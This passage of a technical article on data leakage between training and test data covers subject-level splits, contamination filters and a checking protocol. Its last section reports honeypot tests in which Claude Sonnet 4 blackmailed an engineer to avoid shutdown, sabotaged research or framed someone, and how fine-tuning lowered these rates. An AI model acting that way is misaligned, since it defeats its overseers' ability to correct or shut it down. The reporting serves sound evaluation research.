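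Tong and colleagues caution that the two columns differ in procedure as well as in the unit of division. For the scores with people held out, they split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, so that every question was tested. For the random division, they used single test sets of 20%. The detectors train on broadly similar amounts of data either way, and the perturbation score for Llama hardly moved, so the change of procedure probably explains little of the 14-point rise. Running the same rotation twice, once over people and once over questions, would settle how much it explains.

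The paper's text and table are also inconsistent. The text gives 0.730 where the table has 0.765. According to the text, the researchers did not complete the audit for Mistral and Qwen, but the table includes both. The Llama rows are safer evidence, and the hidden-state detector gains at least 14 points on the known questions whether the correct figure is 0.730 or 0.765.

### Brain scans with random labels

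Medical imaging is a more extreme case. A magnetic resonance scan of the brain is three-dimensional, but many neural networks process it one flat slice at a time. Slices from one person look much alike, so dividing the slices randomly puts near-copies in both the training and test sets.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three networks to tell patients from healthy people and divided each dataset both by slice and by person. The table gives the average percentage of test slices that the three networks classified correctly.

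| Dataset | People | Divided by person | Divided by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 67 | 97 |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68 | 96 |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 55 | 99 |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48 | 95 |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 49 | 95 |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51 | 95 |

Half the people in each dataset were patients, so guessing gives 50%. On both Parkinson's datasets, the networks did no better than guessing on new people, yet dividing the data by slice gave a score of about 95%. Reducing the OASIS sample from 200 people to 34 lowered the score for new people by 12 points and slightly raised the misleading score from dividing by slice.

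In the last row, Yagis and colleagues replaced each person's diagnosis with a random label. There was no real difference between the two groups to learn, so the 95% comes entirely from recognising people. An evaluator of the question-ending rule could use the same control. They would give each of the 40 training subjects a random ending, fine-tune a model on them, and test it on those subjects in new frames. If this model also gets 95% of the endings right, a score of 95% on familiar subjects in the real experiment is no evidence that the model learned the rule. The control sets an upper limit on what memory might contribute, because a model may memorise less when there is a real rule to learn.

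Yagis and colleagues give one reason their gaps may be too large. Their networks fitted the training slices closely even when the data were divided by person, and better-tuned networks might have done better on new people. They cite another study, of 666 people from ADNI, in which accuracy was 79% when the data were divided by person and 100% when they were divided by slice, a gap of 21 points.

Comparisons between published papers show a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence because the studies also differ in other ways. *More slices, less truth* (2022) reports that medical imaging studies usually claim over 95% accuracy when they test on randomly chosen images, and 60 to 90% when they test on patients not used in training. These studies also cover different diseases and use different scanners and networks. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024) found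 the same error in studies of brain activity recordings. It says the size of the error probably depends on the number of people and on how easily a model can learn patterns specific to one person. The results for the two detectors in ScientistQA are consistent with this.

### Must whole people always be held out?

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) make the best-known argument for dividing data by person in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They imagine four people who each walk at a constant speed: two healthy people at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a program tested on someone left out of its training data would be right about half the time. But if ten recordings of each person are divided at random, the program is trained and tested on the same people.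 It can learn that the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, so it scores 100% by recognising people, which is easier than recognising the disease.

The same effect appeared in real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone during activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. A program had to name the activity from 2.56 seconds of movement. Dividing the data by recording gave an error rate of about 2%, even with only two people. Dividing them by person gave an error rate of 27% with two people and 9% with 30, and about 7% when the program was trained on all but one person at a time.

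They used a simulation to check both estimates against the true error. Each simulated measurement combined an effect of the disease, a constant characteristic of the person and variation from moment to moment. They measured the true error by testing the trained programs on ten more simulated people. The estimate from dividing the data by person was close to it, while the estimate from dividing by recording was far too low. The difference shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart. Adding subjects to a behavioural battery may not have the same effect, since each prompt names its subject.

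Little and colleagues (2017) replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little calls the original article important and agrees on the mechanism, in which a complex predictor picks up a confounded relationship between identity and diagnosis. But he says dividing the data by person does not fix this problem.

Dividing the data differently changes only the reported score and leaves the confounding in the data and the trained predictor. A program that has learned to recognise four walkers is equally useless under either division. The lower score for new people can also mislead. In the smartphone data, the error for new people fell from 27% to 9% simply because more people took part. A score from a small study therefore partly reflects the study's size, and a reader who judged the method by that score could reject one that would work well with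 more people.

Saeb and colleagues answer the second point well. In their simulation, the error estimated by dividing the data by person tracked the true error as the number of people changed. The estimate was therefore accurate for the program as trained, though not for one trained on more data. The first point stands, but it is a reason to collect better data and does not make dividing by recording more accurate.

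How the data should be divided depends on which population the score is meant to describe. Little points out that the case for dividing by person assumes every future prediction will concern someone new. Saeb and colleagues accept that this is not always true. They would hold out whole people for diagnosis, where the assumption holds, but for prognosis, where a program follows one patient over time, they would train on that patient's earlier records and test on later ones.

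Studies on the same topic can divide their data differently. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026) reviews one study that built a separate model for each woman, two that pooled all the women's days and divided them at random, and one that held out one woman at a time. Only the last method estimates how well a model would work for a woman who was not in the study. A test of the question-ending rule needs the same kind of estimate.

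### Sorting an existing test by overlap

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three popular tests of factual knowledge whose creators had divided the questions at random. None contained exact duplicates. The researchers compared 1,000 questions from each test with training questions that had similar answers, and found that 28 to 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data. Most repeats differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Between 58 and 72% of the test answers also appeared as answers in training.

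They then scored existing systems on each group. The table shows the percentage correct on one of the tests, Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller model of the same kind | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
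| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than a program that only copies. About a third of the questions are repeated, and they account for roughly 83% of BART's correct answers, compared with 45% of Fusion-in-Decoder's. T5-11B leads on repeated questions but is far behind Fusion-in-Decoder on new ones.

All these systems are now old. BART's near-zero score is weak evidence about whether it could learn a rule, because a model can't infer who voiced Max from other trivia questions.

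A high overlap between training and test data does not always mean a large error. *StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) checked for this overlap in bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning tasks. In task 17, about the positions of objects, 23.2% of the test samples also appeared in the training data. For task 19, about finding a path, the paper compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of the test samples had a match. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different matching rules.

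Shi and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores on these tasks to flaws in the dataset, and list this overlap first. But the mixture formula from earlier limits how much it can explain. A model cannot score above 100% on the repeated items, so its rate g on the others must satisfy

g ≥ (observed rate − r) / (1 − r)

On task 19, one earlier model scored 99.98%. With r = 0.802, it must have got at least 99.9% of the unmatched samples right. Another model scored only 49.8% on the same task, so it can't have made much use of the repeats.

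Shi and colleagues list another flaw that is a better explanation. Every story in both the training and test sets uses the same four names, so the test never held out a subject. They cite earlier work in which performance fell dramatically when the names were new.

The StepGame dataset uses 26 names and describes chains of positions. It allows 10,400 one-step stories and almost 24 million two-step stories, before any variation in wording. The overlap between the training and test sets was 1.09%, all of it among the one-step stories. The StepGame paper's best model averaged 53% on stories of one to five steps. Comparing this score with the bAbI scores does not measure leakage, because StepGame also adds irrelevant details to the test stories and requires longer reasoning.

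### When the unseen items are also harder

Popular answers, such as countries and famous people, tend to appear in both training and test questions. Lewis and colleagues point out that when a test is sorted by overlap after the fact, the group without overlap therefore has rarer answers, which are harder for reasons unrelated to these training sets. Random assignment to seen and unseen halves avoids this problem.

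Let m be the score on the repeated items and g the score on the others, as before. Let a be the score the model would have reached on the repeated items if training had not included them. Then

m − g = (m − a) + (a − g)

The first term is the effect of the overlap, and the second is the difference in difficulty. Fusion-in-Decoder's 37-point gap between fully repeated and fully new questions is the sum of both, and the sorted scores alone can't separate them.

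In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of BART on the same questions. They trained the first on a collection of question-answering data, and the second on that collection plus two datasets that teach simple numerical reasoning. For each evaluation set, they scored both versions on questions that neither was likely to have memorised. Because both versions answered the same questions and started from the same pretrained model, neither question difficulty nor pretraining can explain a difference in their scores.

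To find such questions, they measured how similar each evaluation question and its answer were to every training example. They kept a question if its closest match scored below 60 out of 100 and shared no answer words with it. This left 652 of 3,277 questions from DROP, a test of numerical reasoning about passages, and 197 of 1,688 from ROPES, which asks readers to apply a passage to a new situation. The extra training raised scores on these subsets by 9.0% and 25.7%, respectively. Scores on the other evaluation sets did not change significantly.

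This is good evidence that the second version learned something it could apply to new questions. Unlike the trivia questions, these come with a passage that supplies the facts. The subset is unusual, though, because Hartill and colleagues had already removed every DROP question with a numerical answer. Small numbers recur so often that the filter would have rejected most of those questions. They also measured how much g rose with extra training, not the effect of overlap.

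To measure that effect, m − a, a researcher has to train a second model without the overlapping material and score both models on the same items. The rotated division described earlier requires no extra training for this, because two of its three models trained on otters and one did not. Comparing the answers about otters from a model that trained on them and the one that did not, in frames that both trained on, gives a seen-unseen gap that compares each subject with itself.

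### A gap with another cause

Even a large gap in scores between two sets of comparable tasks may not come from memorisation. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, studied a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They left the underlying model unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the system's instructions after reading its attempts at 24 training tasks. They used another 24 tasks to choose the best of seven versions and 500 more to test it. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

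The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, measured the quality of the citations and was zero if the answer was wrong. The chosen instructions raised it by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on the test tasks (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Nearly half of the words in these instructions were an answer key to training questions.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answer key contributed nothing to the gap. On the 24 training questions, the new instructions raised the reward by 0.090, about as much as on new topics, and did not change the share of correct answers. On 96 fresh questions about the training topics, the reward rose by 0.071 for topics covered by the answer key and by 0.154 for the others.

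These samples are small. If the gains vary as much from task to task as they did in the main test, the margin of error on 0.090 is about 0.13 either way, a range that includes 0.202. A stronger argument is that the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so answers copied from the training questions could hardly have helped with them.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner on a few tasks with a noisy judge, the selection effect described earlier. Two repetitions with other random seeds support this. Their gains on new topics were fairly steady, at 0.130 and 0.112, while the gap between validation and test was 0.123 in the first run and 0.160 and 0.034 in the repetitions. A developer who reported the validation gain from the first run would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. The 500 tasks on new topics exposed this error, although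 its cause was not the one the answer key suggested.

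## Checks for leakage between training and evaluation data

Even after the data is carefully divided, held-out material can end up in the training data if a script loads an old list or the generator writes about a held-out subject under another name. Evaluators can find many of these leaks by comparing the finished training data with the evaluation battery, first by name, then by wording and then by meaning. They can also look for signs of leakage in the model's scores. Each of these checks misses some leaks and raises some false alarms.

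### Comparing names

The simplest check is to look for subjects that appear in both the training and test lists, and then do the same for frames. If the training list contains otters, oak trees and staplers, and the test list contains herons, kettles and staplers, the evaluator has to remove staplers from one of them. *IRC-Bench* is a test in which a model reads a first-person memory and identifies the person, place or event it describes but doesn't name. It divides 12,337 such answers into 8,635 for training, 1,234 for validation and 2,468 for testing. Its researchers compared every pair of lists and found no answers in common.

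Even when the lists of training and held-out subjects don't overlap, a held-out subject can still appear in the training text. A generated story about an otter may mention a heron on the riverbank, so the search for held-out names described earlier should cover the training answers as well as the prompts. A passing mention of a heron is a much weaker leak than a training item about herons. But if the story ends with a question, it gives the model an example that links herons with that ending, and rewriting a handful of stories takes little work.

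Alias matching extends the search to a subject's other names, such as plurals, Latin names and informal words like "bike". Wikidata, a public database of things and their names, has some of these, but it listed an alias for only 51.2% of the answers in *IRC-Bench*, so evaluators will usually have to add more by hand. Searching for whole words avoids finding "ant" in "elephant", but it doesn't distinguish "mouse" the animal from "mouse" the computer accessory, which the question-ending rule treats differently, so someone has to read the matches.

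The same dataset can appear in collections with different names. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* that the language tests RTE and COPA appear in both of the larger collections FLAN and SuperGLUE. A developer who included FLAN in the training data and tested on SuperGLUE would miss this overlap if they compared only the names of the collections.

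### Two leakage rates for one benchmark

*IRC-Bench* also shows how much a leakage rate depends on what counts as a match. Its published rates measure how often the answer's name still appears in the text from which the model is supposed to infer it, rather than overlap between training and test data.

A language model rewrote each memory to remove the name. A program then searched the 25,161 rewritten texts for every listed alias and removed the 25 (0.1%) that contained one. GPT-4o judged a random sample of 500 test texts and flagged 34 (6.8%). The difference is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 6.8% figure is about two percentage points.

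The program searched only for exact, complete names, and for almost half the answers it had only the main name to search for. The judge saw both the original and the rewritten text and checked whether the name or an "obvious alias" was still there, so partial names could count. In one published example, the answer is "Berkeley Fire of 1923" and the rewritten text still mentions the "disastrous fire of 1923". A search for the full name finds no match in this text, but a judge could reasonably flag it.

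Neither figure is clearly the true rate. If the judge is right, about 315 of the 4,633 test texts reveal at least part of the answer. But the judge was instructed to check for names that appear verbatim, so some of its 34 flags may be mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that no human rated the sample.

### Comparing wording

Exact matching converts both texts to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks for identical strings. It takes seconds and is worth running on every training file. The developers of Olmo 3 filtered their data, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found copied ZebraLogic puzzles in one of the fine-tuning datasets. The developers have since corrected this.

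Substring matching looks for any stretch of a fixed length, such as 50 characters, that occurs in both the training text and the test text, so it can find a test prompt copied into the middle of a longer document. An n-gram check does the same with n consecutive words. "Explain otters to a child" contains three 3-grams ("explain otters to", "otters to a" and "to a child"), and "explain herons to a child" shares only the last of them. Developers of large models have used values of n from 10 to 20, because two texts rarely share such a long run of words by chance.

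These lengths suit long documents better than short prompts. "Explain otters to a child" has only five words, so a 13-gram check of the prompts would find no overlap even if the training data contained that exact prompt.

Long frames cause false positives in n-gram checks. Suppose a frame reads "write an entry for a children's encyclopedia in no more than eighty words about X", with otters as the subject in training and herons in evaluation. The two prompts share a run of 14 words, so a 13-gram check flags the heron item, although its subject is new and the evaluator reused the frame on purpose. The evaluator can avoid this by deleting the frame's text before comparing, or by counting a match only if it includes the subject.

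Finding no overlap can also lead to too broad a conclusion. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail, a model that checks another system's planned actions for safety, and compared its training data with six groups of text from two test benchmarks. Short n-grams overlapped, as they would in any two English texts, but at 10 and 13 words the overlap was 0%. The paper correctly interprets this as no evidence of verbatim leakage, but also suggests that the test results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. The check cannot establish this because GPT-5.4 had produced the training tasks by rewriting tasks from other safety benchmarks, and rewriting breaks up long runs of shared words even where the underlying task stays the same.

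MinHash is a fast way to estimate how much content two texts share, measured by their Jaccard similarity. This is the number of different pieces (words or n-grams) found in both texts divided by the number found in either. A hash function gives every piece a random-looking number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. Every piece in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability that the two minimums match equals the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions, for example 200, and uses the fraction of matches as the estimate.

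The table compares three test prompts with the training prompt "explain otters to a child", using single words as the pieces.

| Test prompt | Jaccard similarity | Is the subject in the training prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain otters to a child | 1.00 | yes |
| Explain herons to a child | 0.67 | no |
| Describe the otter for a five-year-old | 0.10 | yes |

A filter that removed everything above 0.5 would discard the legitimate heron item and keep the paraphrase about otters.

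### Comparing meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the geometric length of each list. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Spiesberger and colleagues compared it with several word-based measures on duplicates they had written themselves, and it was usually better at distinguishing duplicates from other pairs. A second model is still needed to judge the closest pairs.

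They used this method to search Olmo 3's training data. They embedded 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text in five datasets. For each test item and each dataset, they selected 100 texts from the most similar 0.1% and asked a Gemini model whether each was a semantic duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs the first had flagged.

The search found duplicates of every MBPP task, as mentioned earlier, and at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the 468 competition programming problems in CodeForces. No similarity cut-off could have replaced the judge, because fewer than 1% of pairs below 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8 only 60 to 85% were. Checking only the closest text to each problem was not enough either, because that text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

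The researchers then ran published filters on the confirmed duplicates. The table gives the percentage of duplicate pairs that each one removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character substring match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash (similarity of at least 0.8) with a 13-gram check | 0.09 | 0.00 |
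| Detector of copied code | – | 0.21 |
| Embeddings designed for code | – | 0.20 |
| All of these together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, neither problem was a rewording of the other, but the same algorithm solved both. One MBPP task, to sort a dictionary by value, matched code whose only explanation was a comment in Chinese.

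The percentages would probably be higher on unfiltered data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered theirs and may have removed duplicates that are easy to catch by their wording. The percentages also depend on how duplicates are defined. Close restatements, paraphrases and translations (into another human or programming language) make up only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP sample. If only these counted, all the filters together might have caught as many as 40% of the CodeForces duplicates, but only about 2% of the MBPP ones. The filters therefore clearly fail on MBPP under either definition, while their result on CodeForces depends on whether two problems with the same solution count as duplicates.

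### How often the judge is wrong

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. But when the training problem was a harder one that included the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It also counted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. Because the misses outweigh the false alarms in these figures, the researchers regard their contamination estimates as lower bounds.

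This is convincing for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could produce. The CodeForces estimate is less certain. The search confirmed 1,150 pairs, which could be as few as 0.5% of the pairs examined, since each of the 468 problems had up to 500 candidates. A false alarm rate of 0.5% after both rounds of judging would produce about as many, and a hand-labelled sample with about 23 CodeForces pairs per category is too small to rule out that rate.

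The same problem affects any search for something rare. Let π be the share of examined pairs that really are duplicates, s the share of duplicates that the judge recognises, and f the share of non-duplicates that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged pairs that are real is then

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If 1% of evaluation items are leaked, and a check flags 96% of leaked items and 5% of clean ones, about 16% of the flagged items are actually leaked. An evaluator who dropped every flagged item would discard mostly good ones, so a person or a second judge should review the flagged pairs of training and evaluation items before anyone deletes anything.

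The definition of a semantic duplicate used for the benchmarks doesn't work for a behavioural rule, because a model that learns the rule from otters should be able to apply it to herons. It is better to ask the judge separately whether the two prompts have the same or closely related subjects, and whether they make the same kind of request. The answers also show whether the evaluator assigned an item to the right group, such as the group of items with a new subject and a familiar frame.

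### Comparing every pair

An experimenter who owns the training data can check much more thoroughly than someone searching a pretraining corpus. In the running example, 400 of the 720 items have a new subject, a new frame or both. Suppose the generator has written 5,000 training examples, about 16 for each of the other 320 items. Comparing every training example with each of the 400 test items takes 2 million comparisons. The experimenter has to embed only 5,400 texts, and an ordinary computer can calculate the similarities in seconds. Exact Jaccard similarities are also quick to compute at this size, so MinHash is unnecessary. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, had to compare each test item with about 350 million texts, even after sampling the pretraining data.

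Judging takes the most compute. If each pair takes 300 tokens, judging all 2 million pairs would take 600 million tokens. Judging only the 20 closest training examples for each test item takes 8,000 pairs and 2.4 million tokens. Test items with a familiar frame will have many close neighbours that share only the frame, so the experimenter should choose their 20 by comparing subjects or whole answers, with the frame's wording removed.

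The experimenter can also measure how many leaks the check misses, for example by writing paraphrases of 50 test items, adding them to a copy of the training data and running the check on that copy. If the check finds 45 of them, it catches about 90% of paraphrases of that kind. The experimenter then deletes the copy so that the model is never trained on the added text.

This detection rate helps estimate the remaining error. Suppose the check finds duplicates of 18 test items in the real training data, and the experimenter removes those duplicates. At a detection rate of 90%, about 20 items had duplicates and two still do, which is 0.5% of the battery. If the model scores 60 points higher on seen items than on unseen ones, the earlier formula r(m − g) implies that those two raise the overall score by about 0.3 points. This estimate covers only the kinds of leak that the planted examples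 represent.

### Signs of leakage in the scores

Leakage shrinks the performance gap between seen and unseen items, because the supposedly unseen items are then familiar too. A large gap is therefore not a sign of leakage. A model with no gap may have learned the rule, or it may have trained on the whole battery.

An evaluator can check for leakage by testing the model on new items of the same kind as the held-out battery, written after training by someone who has not seen the training data. If the model scores 80% on the battery and 55% on the new items, the battery has probably leaked or someone has tuned the model to it. The new items must be as difficult as the originals, which the evaluator can partly check with a model that never trained on the rule.

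Another sign of leakage is a score that rises with similarity to the training data. The evaluator finds each test item's closest training example and compares the rule expression rate across bands of similarity. A rate of 85% in the closest half and 50% in the other half deserves investigation, but it doesn't prove leakage, because a model that has partly learned the rule may apply it more reliably to animals that resemble the otters in its training data. Reading the closest pairs shows whether they are duplicates. If they aren't, the trend is still worth reporting because it describes how far the behaviour generalises.

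### Testing a model without its training data

People outside the company that trained a model usually can't compare the evaluation texts with the training data, because they don't have that data. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduces an indirect test called CoDeC. It relies on the fact that a model usually predicts a text better after reading another example from the same dataset, because the example shows it the style and format. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised.

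For each text x in the dataset, CoDeC calculates the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of x, first alone and then after one other text from the dataset. Let Δ(x) be the second average minus the first. The contamination score is the share of texts for which Δ(x) is negative. If the average rises from −2.1 to −1.8, the added text helped the model predict x, and x does not count towards the score. If the average falls from −0.4 to −0.6, x does count.

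Zawalski and colleagues tried this on 13 models with published training data. The score separated datasets a model had trained on from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 to 0.896 for three older methods. The unseen datasets were mostly newer than the models, so some of the separation could reflect other differences between the two groups. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and the score rose above 90% every time. About 100 texts were enough for a stable result.

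CoDeC requires the model's token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. It also provides little information about individual items. After a model was fine-tuned on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues therefore caution that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since closely related material can have the same effect.

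CoDeC is a poor check on the split between training and held-out items in a behavioural experiment, because the two sets resemble each other in style and the fine-tuned model could get a high contamination score even if nothing had leaked. It is more useful before fine-tuning, when a test battery includes prompts from a public benchmark and the experimenter wants to know whether the original model was already trained on that benchmark or something similar.

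### What the model brings from pretraining

Held-out subjects such as herons have usually appeared in pretraining. *IRC-Bench* does not count such exposure as a leak, because a model has to know about a person or place to recognise it from a description. For the same reason, it is harmless for a model to know that herons are alive, but it is a problem if the model tends to end answers about them with a question.

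To measure this habit, the experimenter runs the whole battery on the model before fine-tuning, with the same settings and grader. Besides showing how much fine-tuning has added to the overall rate, as in the submarine example, this baseline can correct the seen-unseen gap for differences that existed from the start. Let m₀ and m₁ be the rates on the training items before and after fine-tuning, and g₀ and g₁ the rates on the held-out items. The corrected gap is

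(m₁ − m₀) − (g₁ − g₀)

If the training items rise from 20% to 95% and the held-out items from 5% to 60%, the gap after training is 35 points. Since 15 of those points were there before training, the corrected gap is 20 points.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove every effect of pretraining. Suppose a model never ends its answers about herons or lichens with a question before fine-tuning, but afterward does so 90% of the time for herons and 50% for lichens. Pretraining may well explain the difference, since the pretraining data contains far more text about herons, but subtracting the baselines leaves the difference unchanged because both are zero. Reporting results for common and rare subjects separately would reveal this effect, and testing on the invented subjects described earlier would too.

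A baseline can also be low because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer was wanted. In *IRC-Bench*, Llama 3.1 8B gave the exact answer in 13.9% of cases with instructions alone, 17.8% with five worked examples in the prompt, and 38.9% after fine-tuning. None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning data. The gain is 25 points over the lower baseline and 21 over the higher one, and some of it may still come from learning the form of the answer.

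A useful second baseline for a behavioural rule is to state the rule in the prompt and run the battery on the original model. If the model then gets 95% of the endings right, it can classify the subjects, so a low score after fine-tuning must have another cause.

Neither baseline replaces the control run on ordinary data described earlier, which should start from the same model. Spiesberger and colleagues couldn't inspect the pretraining data of the Qwen models, but any earlier exposure was the same for the clean and contaminated runs.

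### A checking protocol

1. Intersect the lists of subjects and frames. Search the training prompts, the training answers and the generator's instructions for every held-out name and alias.
2. Run an exact match on every file used in training, including any ordinary data mixed in.
3. Measure word overlap for every pair of training and test texts, with the frames' wording removed and n no larger than the shortest text.
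4. Embed all the texts and send the closest pairs to a judge. Read every pair it flags and a random sample of those it passes.
5. Plant paraphrases in a copy of the training data and record how many the procedure finds.
6. Delete leaked examples from the training data and repeat the checks. If the model has already been trained, leave the affected test items out of the headline score instead.
7. Run the battery on the original model, once as it stands and once with the rule stated in the prompt.
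8. After fine-tuning, compare the scores across bands of similarity. If anything looks suspicious, write fresh items.

Deleting a training example is better than deleting a test item because it preserves the battery's balance. Below is what to publish for the running example, with invented figures.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the lists | 0 of 20 held-out subjects, 0 of 4 held-out frames |
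| Held-out names in the training text | 7 stories, all rewritten before training |
| Longest run of shared words outside the frames | 4 words |
| Search by meaning | names of the embedding model and judge, the judge's prompt, 20 closest examples per test item |
| Result of that search | 31 pairs flagged, 6 confirmed by reading, 6 training examples deleted |
| Detection rate | 45 of 50 planted paraphrases |
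| Rate before fine-tuning | 12% on trigger items, 3% on control items |
| Rate after fine-tuning | 70% on trigger items, 5% on control items |

The conclusion should name the kind of leakage that the checks could have found. A result such as "no shared run of 13 words" concerns only copying. An experimenter who wants to claim that the test contains no paraphrases of training items has to search for them, and should report the search's detection rate with the result.

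## Held-out prompts in published studies of trained behaviour

Recent studies of trained behaviour usually test on new prompts. Some researchers take these prompts from the same collection as the training data, while others use subjects or settings that the training never covered. A rule expression rate of 80% supports a much broader claim in the second kind of study.

### Training on scenarios like the test

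Anthropic encountered this difference while trying to remove a serious fault from its Claude Sonnet 4 model. In fictional tests called honeypots, the model worked as an autonomous agent with a strong goal and came across an unethical way to protect the goal or itself, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any extra training, the model misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three honeypots, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

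The researchers first fine-tuned the model on new scenarios structured like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had resisted the temptation. This training lowered the rate only to 15%.

Improving the answers helped far more. The researchers generated new answers with an extra passage in the assistant's instructions, such as one telling it to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the passage before training. In the new answers, the assistant was more likely to reason about the ethics of the situation instead of simply ignoring the temptation. Training on the best set of these answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

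| Fine-tuning data | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| scenarios like the test, temptation resisted | 30 | 15% |
| scenarios like the test, better-reasoned answers | about 30 | about 3% |
| a larger set of the same kind | about 85 | about 1% |
| advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots nearly eliminated the fault on the honeypots, but it did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is an example of shallow generalisation in behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the honeypots no longer detect a problem that is still largely present.

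The training of two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, did include scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. The later models differ from it in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### A smaller dataset that looked less like the test

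The advice dataset in the last row of the table contains conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The assistant has no goal of its own to protect and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment.

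The model is very unlikely to have memorized responses to a blackmail scenario from the advice conversations. A low rate of misbehaviour on honeypots after this training is therefore better evidence of a general change than the same rate after training on honeypots.

Dissimilar data alone was not enough, however. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. The honeypot-like data also had better-reasoned answers, but they were produced by a different procedure. A cleaner comparison would apply the same rewriting to both datasets.

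The advice data was also not fully independent of the test. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. The honeypots therefore tested a theme that had shaped the training data, though in a new setting, much as a description of the test shaped Checkervarty's detailed prompts. This overlap affects the automated assessment less because that assessment covers more kinds of misbehaviour.

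The researchers also used the honeypot rate to compare many versions of their data, so the honeypots served partly as a validation set. They list eight versions of the added passage. Picking the best of eight probably explains little of the fall from 15% to 3%, but the 3% is likely to be slightly too low.

Two smaller results concern the setting of a prompt. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a set of tests that always used "Claude" would have underestimated the problem. In another experiment, researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied general instructions to simple conversations containing harmful requests, without changing the requests. Although the tools were never useful for the task, including these versions in training gave a small but significant improvement on the honeypots. Varying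 the setting can therefore improve generalisation even when the subjects stay the same.

### Narrow faults and familiar deployment

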